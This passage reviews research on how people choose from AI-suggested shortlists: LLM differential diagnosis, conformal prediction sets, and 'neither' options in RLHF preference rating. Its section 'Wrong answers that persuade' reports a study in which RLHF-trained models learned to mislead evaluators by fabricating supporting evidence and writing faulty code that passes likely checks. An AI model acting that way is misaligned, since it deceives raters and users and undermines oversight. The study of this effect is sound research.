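Physicians who form their own diagnosis before seeing suggestions may also ignore good ones. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped substantially when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterward. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians wrote their own lists for 302 difficult cases before using an AI model. The AI's top ten included the right diagnosis in 59.1% of cases, but the clinicians' revised lists did so in only 51.7%, so the clinicians had apparently passed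 over some right answers. Because they all wrote their own lists first, the trial can't show whether seeing the AI's list earlier would have helped.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to see an AI's analysis, including five possible diagnoses, either before or after giving their own answers. Average scores were 85% for clinicians who saw the analysis first and 82% for those who saw it afterward, compared with 75% before any AI help. The 3-point difference wasn't statistically significant, but clinicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

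This result doesn't settle the question for lists that omit the right diagnosis, because the researchers didn't analyze those cases separately. The AI alone scored about 87%, so deferring to it was usually the right choice, and a procedure that makes physicians more skeptical of it will tend to score poorly.

The trial also showed that the AI system often repeated diagnoses clinicians had already given it, which a physician could easily mistake for a second opinion. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the system to analyze the case independently, but its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

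Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight language models, with and without a clinician's list that lacked the right diagnosis. The clinician's list made the models less likely to include the right diagnosis in their own lists, by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models tested. A simpler precaution is to have the model produce its list before it receives the clinician's.

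### Asking for evidence instead of a list

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. The physician names the possible illnesses, and the machine gives evidence for and against each one without recommending any. Miller argues that people can't fixate on a recommendation if there isn't one. He also cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice. This helped them disregard wrong advice but didn't significantly improve their overall performance, and it was the approach participants liked least.

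Tests of evaluative AI have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that it led to more accurate decisions than giving recommendations did. Participants also relied less on the machine, but ignored good evidence slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement, and its participants paid little attention to the evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a working version that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, but does not report a trial with physicians.

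The method removes the AI's list, but the physician's own list can also be entirely wrong. If a physician names three wrong illnesses, the AI can help by showing that the evidence counts against all three. The physician must then notice this and think of a fourth, which is the same task as adding a diagnosis missing from the AI's list.

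## Prediction sets that forbid answers from outside the list

Most of the remedies described so far make it easier for people to reject a list or add to it. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue instead that people should choose only from a short list of answers drawn up by software, even though the list will sometimes contain no correct answer.

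When a program suggests a single answer, people have to know when to follow it and when to overrule it, and researchers have struggled to help them do this well. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez argue that letting people answer from outside a list brings back the same problem, because good results again depend on sensing when the list is wrong. People who must choose from the list don't have to make that judgment, and the designer can instead control both sources of error: how often the list omits the right answer, and how many wrong answers people have to distinguish from the right one. They note that pilots already work under similar limits, since automated systems stop them from taking certain actions in flight.

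### How conformal prediction builds a list

The designer uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to control how often every option on a list is wrong. The method works with any classifier, a program that rates how well each possible label fits on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers call the resulting lists prediction sets. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain and criticize the method in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

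The designer first picks alpha, the share of lists that may omit the right answer. Suppose alpha is 20%, and the designer has nine images with known labels that the classifier didn't see in training. Each image's score is 1 minus the classifier's rating of the right label, so a high score means that the classifier gave the right label little support. In order, the nine scores might be

0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.80, 0.93

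The cutoff is the score in position (number of images + 1) × (1 − alpha), rounded up if necessary. Here that is 10 × 0.8, so the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.80. For a new image, the program scores every possible label the same way and keeps those that score 0.80 or less, meaning those rated at least 0.20.

| New image | Classifier's highest ratings | List |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | cat 0.96, dog 0.02 | cat |
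| Blurred | truck 0.48, car 0.27, boat 0.15 | truck, car |
| Very blurred | bear 0.18, dog 0.17, cat 0.15 | (empty) |

If the second image really shows a boat, every label on its list is wrong. We can work out how often this happens by ranking the score of the new image's right label among the other nine. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, that score is equally likely to land in any of the ten places. The list omits the right label only if the score is above 0.80, which puts it in ninth or tenth place. The chance of that is 2 in 10, or 20%.

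This works even with a poor classifier, which produces longer lists rather than more all-wrong ones. But the 20% is an average over many possible sets of test images, and a designer has only one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used 120 test images. With that many, a designer who aims for 5% all-wrong lists could easily end up with 3% or 7%, though more test images would narrow the range.

An empty list obviously omits the correct label, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let people choose any label when the list is empty. Even their strict system has this exception, but people can't trigger it themselves.

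### Strict and lenient lists

In their experiment, 2,751 online workers gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a chair, a boat or a bear, with enough visual noise added to make it hard to recognize. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, while the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. For each photograph, the researchers tested all 16 lists that conformal prediction could produce from the classifier's ranking, ranging from the top label alone to all 16 labels.

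In the strict version, people had to choose from the list. The lenient version encouraged them to do so but added an "Other" option that let them pick any of the remaining labels. The strict version produced higher accuracy at every competitive value of alpha. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot the two accuracy curves but don't give the size of the gap in the text. The curves converge at high values of alpha because many lists are empty, and both versions let people answer on their own when the list is empty.

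An appendix looks at why the lenient version did worse. At every alpha, people gave the right answer when the list omitted it fewer times than they gave a wrong answer when the list contained it. Taken literally, this comparison is unfair to the lenient version, because the wrong answers include labels picked from the list, which the strict version also allows. The documentation for the study's code, copied on ecosyste.ms, describes a better comparison that counts as failures only answers from outside a list that contained the right label. Even that slightly overstates the harm of leniency, since some of those people would have chosen a wrong label from the list if they had stayed within it. The gap in accuracy between the two versions is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

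The best alpha depends on the people as well as the classifier. Lowering alpha makes all-wrong lists rarer but makes lists longer overall, and except on easy photographs, people were less accurate with longer lists even when those lists contained the right answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for the best alpha by testing different values on people. To reduce the number of trials, they assume that anyone who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that contains it. They can then infer from one person's answer what would have happened under at least half of the remaining values. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because seeing a photograph with one list could affect a person's answer when they see it again with another.

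### When leaving the list pays

Whether to let people leave the list depends on three numbers. One is alpha, the share of lists that are all wrong. Another is the recovery rate, the share of all-wrong lists on which people leave and give the right answer. The third is the straying rate, the share of the other lists on which people leave and lose a right answer that they would otherwise have given. Then

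change in accuracy = alpha × recovery rate − (1 − alpha) × straying rate

Suppose alpha is 5%, and 5% of lists omit the right answer. If people recover the right answer on 40% of those lists, accuracy rises by 2 points. If they wrongly go outside the list on only 3% of the others, accuracy falls by 2.85 points, so allowing outside answers lowers accuracy by 0.85 points overall. People in this example are far more likely to leave a bad list than a good one, but they still do worse than if they had to choose from the list, because there are 19 good lists for every bad one.

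Leaving pays only if the straying rate is below the recovery rate multiplied by alpha / (1 − alpha). With a recovery rate of 40%, the limits are:

| All-wrong lists (alpha) | Gain from recovered answers | Highest straying rate that still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2 points | 2.1% |
| 20% | 8 points | 10% |
| 50% | 20 points | 40% |

Strict lists therefore make the most sense when the designer knows that few lists will lack a correct option. They would make no sense for the Houston lineups, where an estimated 65% lacked the culprit.

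A recovery rate of 40% may also be too high for images, because the ones that mislead a classifier tend to be hard for people too. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found this pattern in a preregistered trial with 450 people. The tasks were to name objects in photographs, emotions in Reddit comments, and types of names in Wikipedia sentences. Some people had no help, some saw the classifier's top three labels, and some saw conformal lists of varying length. Everyone could answer from outside the list. Conformal lists led to higher accuracy than fixed lists of three on all three tasks, although the two had similar coverage.

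The researchers told people how often the lists would contain the right answer: 94%, 92% and 98% of the time on the three tasks. People with conformal lists chose from them 95%, 92% and 99% of the time, so they answered from outside the lists about as often as the lists lacked the right answer. These similar rates don't show that people rejected the lists that lacked it. On the photographs, about 6% of conformal lists lacked the right answer, and people rejected about 5% of all conformal lists. If they had rejected lists at random, only about 0.3% of all conformal lists would have both lacked the right answer and been rejected.

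On the Reddit comments, people made most of their errors with lists that contained the right emotion. The lists included it 92% of the time, but people with lists were right only 59% of the time, so all-wrong lists could explain at most 8 of the 41 points of error. When the researchers repeated the task with slightly longer lists (2.77 labels on average instead of 2.49), accuracy fell to 57%. This supports Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's emphasis on short lists, but the trial had no strict version, so it can't show whether forbidding answers from outside the list would have helped.

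The break-even condition also assumes that people who reject the list must immediately give another answer, as they did in the lenient version. An organization could instead treat "none of these" as a request for a second opinion. Suppose that, in the example with an alpha of 5%, every rejected list goes to a second reviewer who is right 90% of the time. The recovered answers add 1.8 points to accuracy, and the wrongly rejected lists subtract only about 0.3, because the reviewer gets most of those cases right. Allowing rejection therefore raises accuracy by 1.5 points, and the second reviewer sees about 5% of the cases. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did not test this, so their result is much weaker evidence against letting people reject the list than against letting them substitute their own answer.

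### What people know that the classifier doesn't

Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set doesn't show which of its labels is most likely, and that there is no single best way to choose from one. In an earlier study, some people decided on an answer first and then checked it against the set, while others used the set to narrow down the options before looking closely.

Hullman and colleagues describe the first approach mathematically. Suppose someone thinks the chances of A, B and C are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, then sees a list of only B and C from a system whose lists contain the right answer 95% of the time. One simple rule leaves 5% for A and divides the other 95% between B and C in their original ratio, which gives B about 63% and C about 32%, whereas a strict system in effect sets A's chance to zero.

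With only 16 possible labels, someone who followed this rule and wanted to be right as often as possible would always choose from the list. The labels off the list would share a 5% chance of being correct, while at least one label on it would have a chance of more than 6%. Choosing a label off the list can make sense only if the person has reason to think that this particular list is worse than average.

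In the photograph experiment, people were unlikely to have such a reason, because they saw the same images as the classifier. A doctor can talk to the patient, notice something that isn't in the record and order another test. Hullman and colleagues note that organizations often keep people in charge because they expect them to have extra information like this. A strict list can prevent people from using it. The Japanese physicians described earlier were still right 31% of the time when the AI's list omitted the right diagnosis, and a strict system would have forbidden all of those answers.

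In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez measure the harm strict lists can do by how often people answer wrongly with the system when they would have been right alone. If shorter lists never make the right answer harder to find, this happens only when the list omits the right answer and the person would have chosen it alone. If 5% of lists omit the right answer and people alone would have been right in 60% of those cases, the system causes harm in 3% of all cases.

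They found that every system that ever shortened the list caused some harm. They propose keeping the lists strict but making them longer until the estimated rate of harm falls below a limit the designer chooses. The systems that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a limit of 1%. A hospital might reasonably accept lower average accuracy to avoid overruling doctors who are right, particularly if it must explain each error to a patient.

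Maximizing accuracy can even favor lists that are often all wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three labels, whose chances of being right are 40%, 35% and 25%. A hypothetical expert often confuses the first label with the others but never confuses the second with the third. If the list contains all three, the expert is right 49% of the time. If it omits the first label, the most likely one, the expert is right whenever the answer is one of the other two, which is 60% of the time. The best strict list is therefore all wrong in 40% of cases. Conformal prediction can't produce this list, because it never drops a label while keeping a less likely one. The example shows that a designer who cares about all-wrong lists has to limit them explicitly.

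### Averages and changed conditions

An alpha of 5% doesn't mean that each list has a 5% chance of containing no correct answer. Hullman and colleagues say this mistake sometimes appears even in published research. No method can guarantee an error rate for each individual case without further assumptions about the data.

Suppose the correct answer is missing from 1% of lists in nine-tenths of cases and from 41% in the remaining tenth. The average is still 5%. With the earlier rates of recovery and straying (40% and 3%), letting people choose answers outside the list in every case would lower accuracy by 0.85 points, as before, but allowing this only in the difficult tenth would raise accuracy by about 1.5 points. The designer would have to identify the difficult cases in advance, perhaps by checking coverage separately for rare diseases or older patients. Some versions of conformal prediction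 can approximately guarantee coverage within such groups, but they need more data.

When people must choose from a list, their accuracy on each kind of case is limited by how often the lists for those cases contain the right answer. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an ideal expert who reaches this limit by always picking the right label when it is listed. If the lists for patients with a rare disease omit it 40% of the time, doctors who must choose from them can correctly diagnose at most 60% of those patients.

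Allowing people to choose answers from outside the list doesn't fully solve this problem. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the classifier was poor at recognizing bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones. People who saw its lists were free to ignore them, but they still tended to do worse on these objects than people who had no help.

The guarantee can also fail overall, because it holds only if new cases resemble the ones the designer used to set the cutoff. A new camera, hospital or disease can make them differ. If the rate of all-wrong lists rose from 5% to 20% and people kept the same rates of recovery and straying, letting them answer outside the list would go from lowering accuracy by 0.85 percentage points to raising it by 5.6. People might also recover more answers if they noticed the change, although Hullman and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

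In an experiment described in *conformal prediction and people* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, people labeled images with a classifier's help, including images unlike those it had learned from. Hullman and colleagues report that prediction sets had their biggest advantage on the unfamiliar images, but that accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher than with fixed-length lists that showed the classifier's ratings.

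A designer who forbids answers from outside the list needs to keep checking a sample of cases against the right answers. In a system that allows outside answers, a sudden rise in their number could warn that something had changed. A strict system loses that warning unless people can record an objection, even one that doesn't change the answer.

### When some errors cost more than others

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested strict lists on decisions instead of labels. They had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a wildfire on a grid of 100 squares. Each turn, the player put out the fire on one burning square. A program that had learned the game rated the burning squares, and the player could choose only from those it rated close to the best. At the best setting, players scored about 30% better than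 those who could choose any burning square, and 2.3% better than the program playing alone. The score was based on how many squares caught fire.

Everyone in the study who saw the program's shortlist had to choose from it, so the study doesn't compare strict lists with ones that allow outside answers. Leaving the best option off the list can also matter less in the game than in labeling, because the second-best square may save nearly as many trees, while a list without the right label contains only wrong answers.

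Some wrong answers are also much more harmful than others. In both the photograph experiment and the study of harm, every mistake counted equally, so calling a truck a car was as bad as calling it a bear. That is fine for photographs but not for diagnosis. Suppose a list for a skin problem contains psoriasis and eczema but omits melanoma, a dangerous cancer, because its chance is only 1%. If missing a melanoma is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the doctor should still refer the patient. A strict list would prevent the doctor from recording melanoma, the one possibility that justifies the referral.

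Some researchers suggest choosing an action instead of a label. Hullman and colleagues describe a result by Kiyani and colleagues about people who want to limit their worst losses and know only the list and its coverage. Such people do best if they find each action's worst outcome across the labels on the list, then take the action whose worst outcome is least bad. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) calls a similar rule a natural instinct, but examines what guarantee about the lists would justify it. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) uses lists to choose actions with low expected losses, and tests the approach in a simple driving simulation with a heavy penalty for collisions.

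A doctor who acts on the worst possibility on the list would refer the patient if the list included melanoma, but this does nothing about a melanoma that the list omits. A designer who wants to forbid answers from outside a medical list should therefore set a more lenient cutoff for dangerous illnesses than for minor ones, even though this makes the lists longer and the choice harder.

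## Comparing AI answers in preference training when all are bad

Language models learn partly from people's choices from shortlists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making chatbots more helpful, a person sees two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they have the language model write many answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

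Lambert points out that the winning answer in a comparison is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer is incorrect. Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the two answers are 1930 and 1890. It opened in 1932, so a sensible rater picks 1930. Training on that choice pushes the model in the right direction, but the label doesn't record that both answers were wrong.

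### What the rater can record

Whether a rater can object to both answers depends on the screen. These are the main designs in use:

| Screen | What the rater can choose | Can the rater reject both answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Graded forced choice | "A is much better" through "B is much better", with no midpoint | No |
| Comparison with a tie | The same, plus "tie" | No, because a tie could mean both good or both bad |
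| Four buttons | A, B, tie, both bad | Yes, but without saying which is less bad |
| Graded comparison with "neither" | Six grades, plus "neither is valid" | Yes, but without saying which is less bad |
| Separate ratings | A score from 1 to 5 for each answer | Yes, by giving both a low score |
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one answer | Yes, one answer at a time |

Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint. Developers often reduce such grades to which answer won, discarding even the strength of the preference.

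Chatbot Arena, a public website, has the best-known voting screen with four buttons. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. LMArena, the organization behind the site, tells visitors they may find that neither answer meets their standards.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public data set for which the chip maker NVIDIA combined two designs. Raters first scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. They then chose one of six grades of preference, or "Neither response is valid" if both answers were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The researchers left out a tie button so that raters would look harder at small differences.

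### Why comparisons have no zero point

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

where e is about 2.718. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Raters should prefer A about 73% of the time whether A scores 3 and B scores 2, or A scores −2 and B scores −3. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change that percentage, and the number added can differ from one prompt to the next. The comparisons therefore can't show whether a score of 2 on some prompt belongs to a good answer or a terrible one.

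Neither more data nor longer lists will fix this. When raters pick the best of several answers, the usual extension of the formula divides e^(score) for each answer by the total for all of them, so any constant added to every score cancels out again.

Arena's leaderboard has the same gap, although it scores whole models instead of single answers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the scores have no natural level, so the organization fixes one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and scores the others relative to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, concludes that developers should test a reward model on how well it predicts new comparisons and how it affects behavior, and should not read its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

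The missing zero point does little harm in the final training step, because the language model learns to favor higher-scoring answers to the same prompt, and a constant raises all their scores equally. It matters when a system must decide whether its best answer is good enough to show anyone, for instance by applying a cut-off to the reward score. A reward model can therefore be excellent at its usual test, picking the better of two answers, and still be useless for making this decision.

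Including "I don't know" among the answers lets ordinary comparisons provide some absolute information about quality, because raters can judge a confident guess against a fixed alternative. But their choices depend on how much they dislike refusals as well as how bad the guess is.

### Adding "neither" to the formula

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, supply the zero point by letting raters reject every answer. They borrow a model from economics, where a shopper can always walk away without buying. Each answer has some value to the rater, plus random variation, and so does rejecting them all. The rater takes whichever comes out highest. If rejection has a score of 0, then

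probability of choosing an answer = e^(its score) / (1 + the sum of e^(score) for all the answers)

probability of choosing "neither" = 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(score) for all the answers)

The 1 is e^0, the contribution of the outside option. The two pairs of scores that looked identical before now lead to very different votes:

| Scores | Picks the better answer | Picks the worse answer | "Neither" | Better answer's share of picks |
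|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and −3 | 11.4% | 4.2% | 84.4% | 73% |
| 3 and 2 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 73% |

We can also use the formula to calculate scores from votes. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its votes to the "neither" votes. If 42 of 100 raters choose A, 18 choose B and 40 choose neither, A scores 0.05 and B scores −0.80. Without the 40 "neither" votes, we would know only that A scores 0.85 higher than B.

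Rho and Lee treat an answer that scores above 0 as acceptable. The standard can vary with the prompt, since a rater may forgive small errors in a story but not in a factual answer, and the scores automatically account for this.

Rebalancing the data can shift the zero point. Developers often rebalance data sets when one label is much more common than another, but Rho and Lee warn against doing that here. Suppose a developer thinks that 40 rejections are too many and deletes 25 of them. B's score becomes the logarithm of 18/15, which is 0.18, so an unacceptable answer has become acceptable even though its text hasn't changed. If nearly every rater is choosing "neither", it is better to improve the model that writes the answers.

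Their experiment used simulated raters instead of people. A small language model continued movie reviews, and sentiment-analysis software rated each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), with 0 as the limit of acceptability. The researchers then added random noise and recorded the simulated choice between two continuations and "neither". The noise was so large that, by the formula, even two continuations at the bottom of the scale would lead to "neither" only 58% of the time. More importantly, the simulated raters followed the same formula that the reward model assumed, so the experiment can't show whether people follow it.

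There is some reason to doubt the formula. If one answer scores −2, the formula predicts that 88% of raters will reject it. The predicted rejection rate falls to 79% when raters see two identical copies of that answer, and to 55% when they see six. Repeating a bad answer should not make raters more willing to accept it. The mistake comes from assuming that the random variation in each answer's value is independent. Rho and Lee consider this assumption tolerable, but not suitable for closely related options, as answers from one language model often are.

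*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity distorts even ordinary comparisons. In a dataset of 1.8 million Arena votes, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes between them that had a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicted, enough to turn a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The researchers attribute this to people judging near-copies on the few details that differ, which makes a small advantage decisive. The effect may also distort reward models, but they did not test that hypothesis.

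### How often people reject both answers

The most extensive evidence is in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyzes about 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose "both are bad" 17.0% of the time and "tie" 18.7%, and picked a winner in the other 64% or so. They rejected both answers more often when both models were weak. Among models whose versions never changed, the rejection rate was about 20% for the weakest third of pairs and 14.5% for the strongest third.

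These rates don't measure correct rejection, because nobody checked whether the rejected answers were bad, and the voting records don't include their text. We also don't know how often voters picked a winner from two wrong answers, which is the false selection that matters most here.

Chen and colleagues model the "both are bad" vote in the same way as the lineup models with an absolute criterion. To find out whether that criterion moves, they followed pairs of unchanged AI models, which voters judged without knowing their names. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

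In the outside-option formula, that rise is equivalent to raters' standards going up by about 0.5 on the score scale, if a tie counts as accepting the answers. An answer that scored 0.3 in 2023 would score −0.2 in 2024.

The trend barely changed when the researchers adjusted for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts, though harder questions might explain some of it. It also appeared within individual network addresses, which the site uses to tell voters apart. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models raised expectations, but voters might also have become better at spotting flaws, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

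People's relative judgments held steady through 2024, with the stronger model in a pair winning about two-thirds of the votes that had a winner. The outside-option formula predicts this when only the standard for an acceptable answer changes.

The models on Arena improved substantially over the period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Developers therefore can't assume that better models will eliminate pairs in which raters consider both answers bad.

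### What happens to rejections and ties

Rejecting both answers often has little or no effect on the scores. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated, a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, just like an ordinary tie, so two useless answers have the same effect as two excellent ones.

A rejected answer can affect the next round on Arena, where people can now continue a conversation with a new pair of models after voting. According to LMArena, if one answer won, both new models receive it as part of the conversation. After a "both bad" vote, each new model receives the rejected answer from its own side of the screen. About 30% of votes come from these later rounds.

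NVIDIA's researchers excluded "neither" votes from their 2024 data set. For its larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports collecting three to five votes on each pair and removing the pair if even one rater said that neither answer was valid. This is reasonable for learning which of two decent answers is better, since a preference between two invalid answers may be mostly noise. But it removes the evidence that could have set a zero point, and the reward model is never trained on the pairs that raters objected to most.

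In the 2024 NVIDIA data, raters couldn't rate two answers as tied, but their votes averaged out to a tie in 22% of pairs. The researchers left those pairs out of training too.

Forcing raters to break ties can make a reward model underestimate the gap between two answers' scores. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) analyses this effect using a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model that includes a setting for how readily people call a tie. Suppose A's score is 1 point above B's, and raters would choose A 58% of the time, B 16% and a tie 27%. If they can't choose a tie and split their ties at random, A gets 71% of the votes, and a reward model would estimate the gap as 0.90 instead of 1. If raters called ties much more readily, so that 58% of votes would be ties, the estimated gap would shrink to 0.58.

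Discarding the ties causes the opposite error in this model. With 27% ties, the remaining votes favor A by 58 to 16, and the inferred gap grows to 1.31. But in the tie model that Bakshi and colleagues used, discarding ties leaves the gap unchanged. The right treatment therefore depends on why people call ties, which can't be determined from the two formulas.

Liu and colleagues found that training with ties worked better than training without them, but they had language models label the ties because suitable human data was scarce. The more recent *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used real votes from three Arena data sets, in which 30% to 40% of votes were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings slightly improved predictions of later votes, by a relative 0.5% to 3% on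 average, and the improvement appeared in nearly all the combinations tested.

Draws seem to reflect the question more than the models. They were 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy, and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. On an easy question, both answers are probably right. But Tang and colleagues didn't separate ordinary ties from "both bad" votes, which made up nearly half of all draws in the larger Arena log. Combining the two makes it hard to learn much about either.

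### How a way out changes the other choices

The outside-option formula assumes that a "neither" button takes votes from each answer in proportion to its share, so the better answer still gets 73% of the remaining picks. Consumer research suggests that people's choices don't follow this pattern.

In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson asked some people to choose a product and gave others the option of choosing nothing. When people could decline, options that were average in every respect lost a larger share than the others. The compromise effect, the usual preference for a middle option, became weaker. The attraction effect, a bias in which a product gains appeal when a similar but clearly worse one appears beside it, became stronger.

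Dhar and Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they want choose nothing if that is allowed, but pick something safe when they have to choose. Forced comparisons of AI answers could have the same bias. A rater who can't tell which of several answers is correct may settle for the one with no obvious faults, and a reward model would then learn to favor bland answers. This is only an analogy, because shoppers choose what they like, while raters often judge facts.

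A rater might also press "neither" because two decent answers are hard to compare, rather than because both are bad. In an experiment published by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in 1992, people imagined seeing a CD player on sale at a bargain price. When it was the only good player on sale, 34% preferred to wait, compared with 46% when a second attractive player was also on sale. Under the outside-option formula, adding an option should never make rejection more likely, but here it did, presumably because the choice had become difficult. A separate tie button and clear instructions should both reduce this problem.

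Instructions can change how people compare options. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. Training people to judge routes either by the points collected or by how good the decisions were moved their choices toward the standard they were taught, and in some cases changing only the wording of the question did too. But in a new game, people taught one of the two standards no longer followed it, perhaps because they were tired. Raters could probably learn a specific meaning for "both are bad", but someone would have to check that they keep using it when the task changes.

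### Wrong answers that persuade

A reject button helps only if raters notice that the answers are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues tested how RLHF affects people's ability to spot wrong answers. Evaluators had a few minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

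Training rewarded answers that looked right, and the models learned to give such answers even though the researchers had not told them to deceive anyone. On the reading questions, the models learned to invent or select evidence that supported a wrong answer. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

Forced choice didn't cause these mistakes, because the evaluators judged one answer at a time and could call it wrong. Comparisons would probably add to the problem. If a rater accepts one wrong answer in three, and the errors are independent, at least one answer will look acceptable in 56% of pairs where both are wrong. Training then makes the chosen style of answer more common. Face-recognition software can similarly find a lookalike when it searches a million photographs, but preference training can also make future wrong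 answers more convincing.

The evaluators had only a few minutes, and experts with more time would presumably catch more errors. But large preference data sets need tens of thousands of judgments, so time limits are hard to avoid.

### The case for comparisons

Comparisons remain the standard method partly because picking the better of two answers is usually quicker than scoring each one. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a rater who can't say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but knows which of two is more accurate. Comparisons also pick up differences that a coarse scale misses. In the 2024 NVIDIA data, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had received the same helpfulness score.

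The evidence that comparisons are more consistent is less clear. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between raters was 0.878 for the final NVIDIA preferences and 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. But agreement on the preferences was only 0.489 before the researchers removed outlying votes, pairs with large disagreements and pairs that averaged out to a tie. The relative votes on Arena are better evidence, because they stayed steady while the same people's absolute standards rose.

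Ratings can train a reward model just as well as comparisons can. Wang and colleagues trained models on both kinds of label for the same prompts and answers, then tested how often each model picked the better of two answers. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and the one trained on plain comparisons scored 91.5%. Weighting the comparisons by strength of preference raised that to 92.7%, and training the ratings model further on weighted comparisons gave 93.7%. The test covers only relative choices, so it doesn't measure the main advantage of ratings when both answers are bad, which is that a rater can give both a 1.

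Chen and colleagues propose always asking raters for a forced choice, then for a separate verdict on whether the answers are acceptable. A rater could then record that 1930 is a better answer than 1890 and that neither is right. On the four-button screen, a rater who reports that neither is right can't also record which is better. The extra question takes time, but asking both would keep the stable relative judgments that rankings need and add the missing zero point.

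The zero point would still drift as expectations rose, so developers would need to adjust labels from different years before combining them. To correct for this kind of drift, Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher people had become each month, then subtracted that estimate from each model's results. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They suggest that platforms keep some unchanged models in circulation for this purpose. Fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter check, because new questions could not affect the results. However, developers might not want to remove all the drift, since an answer that satisfied people in 2023 may no longer do so.

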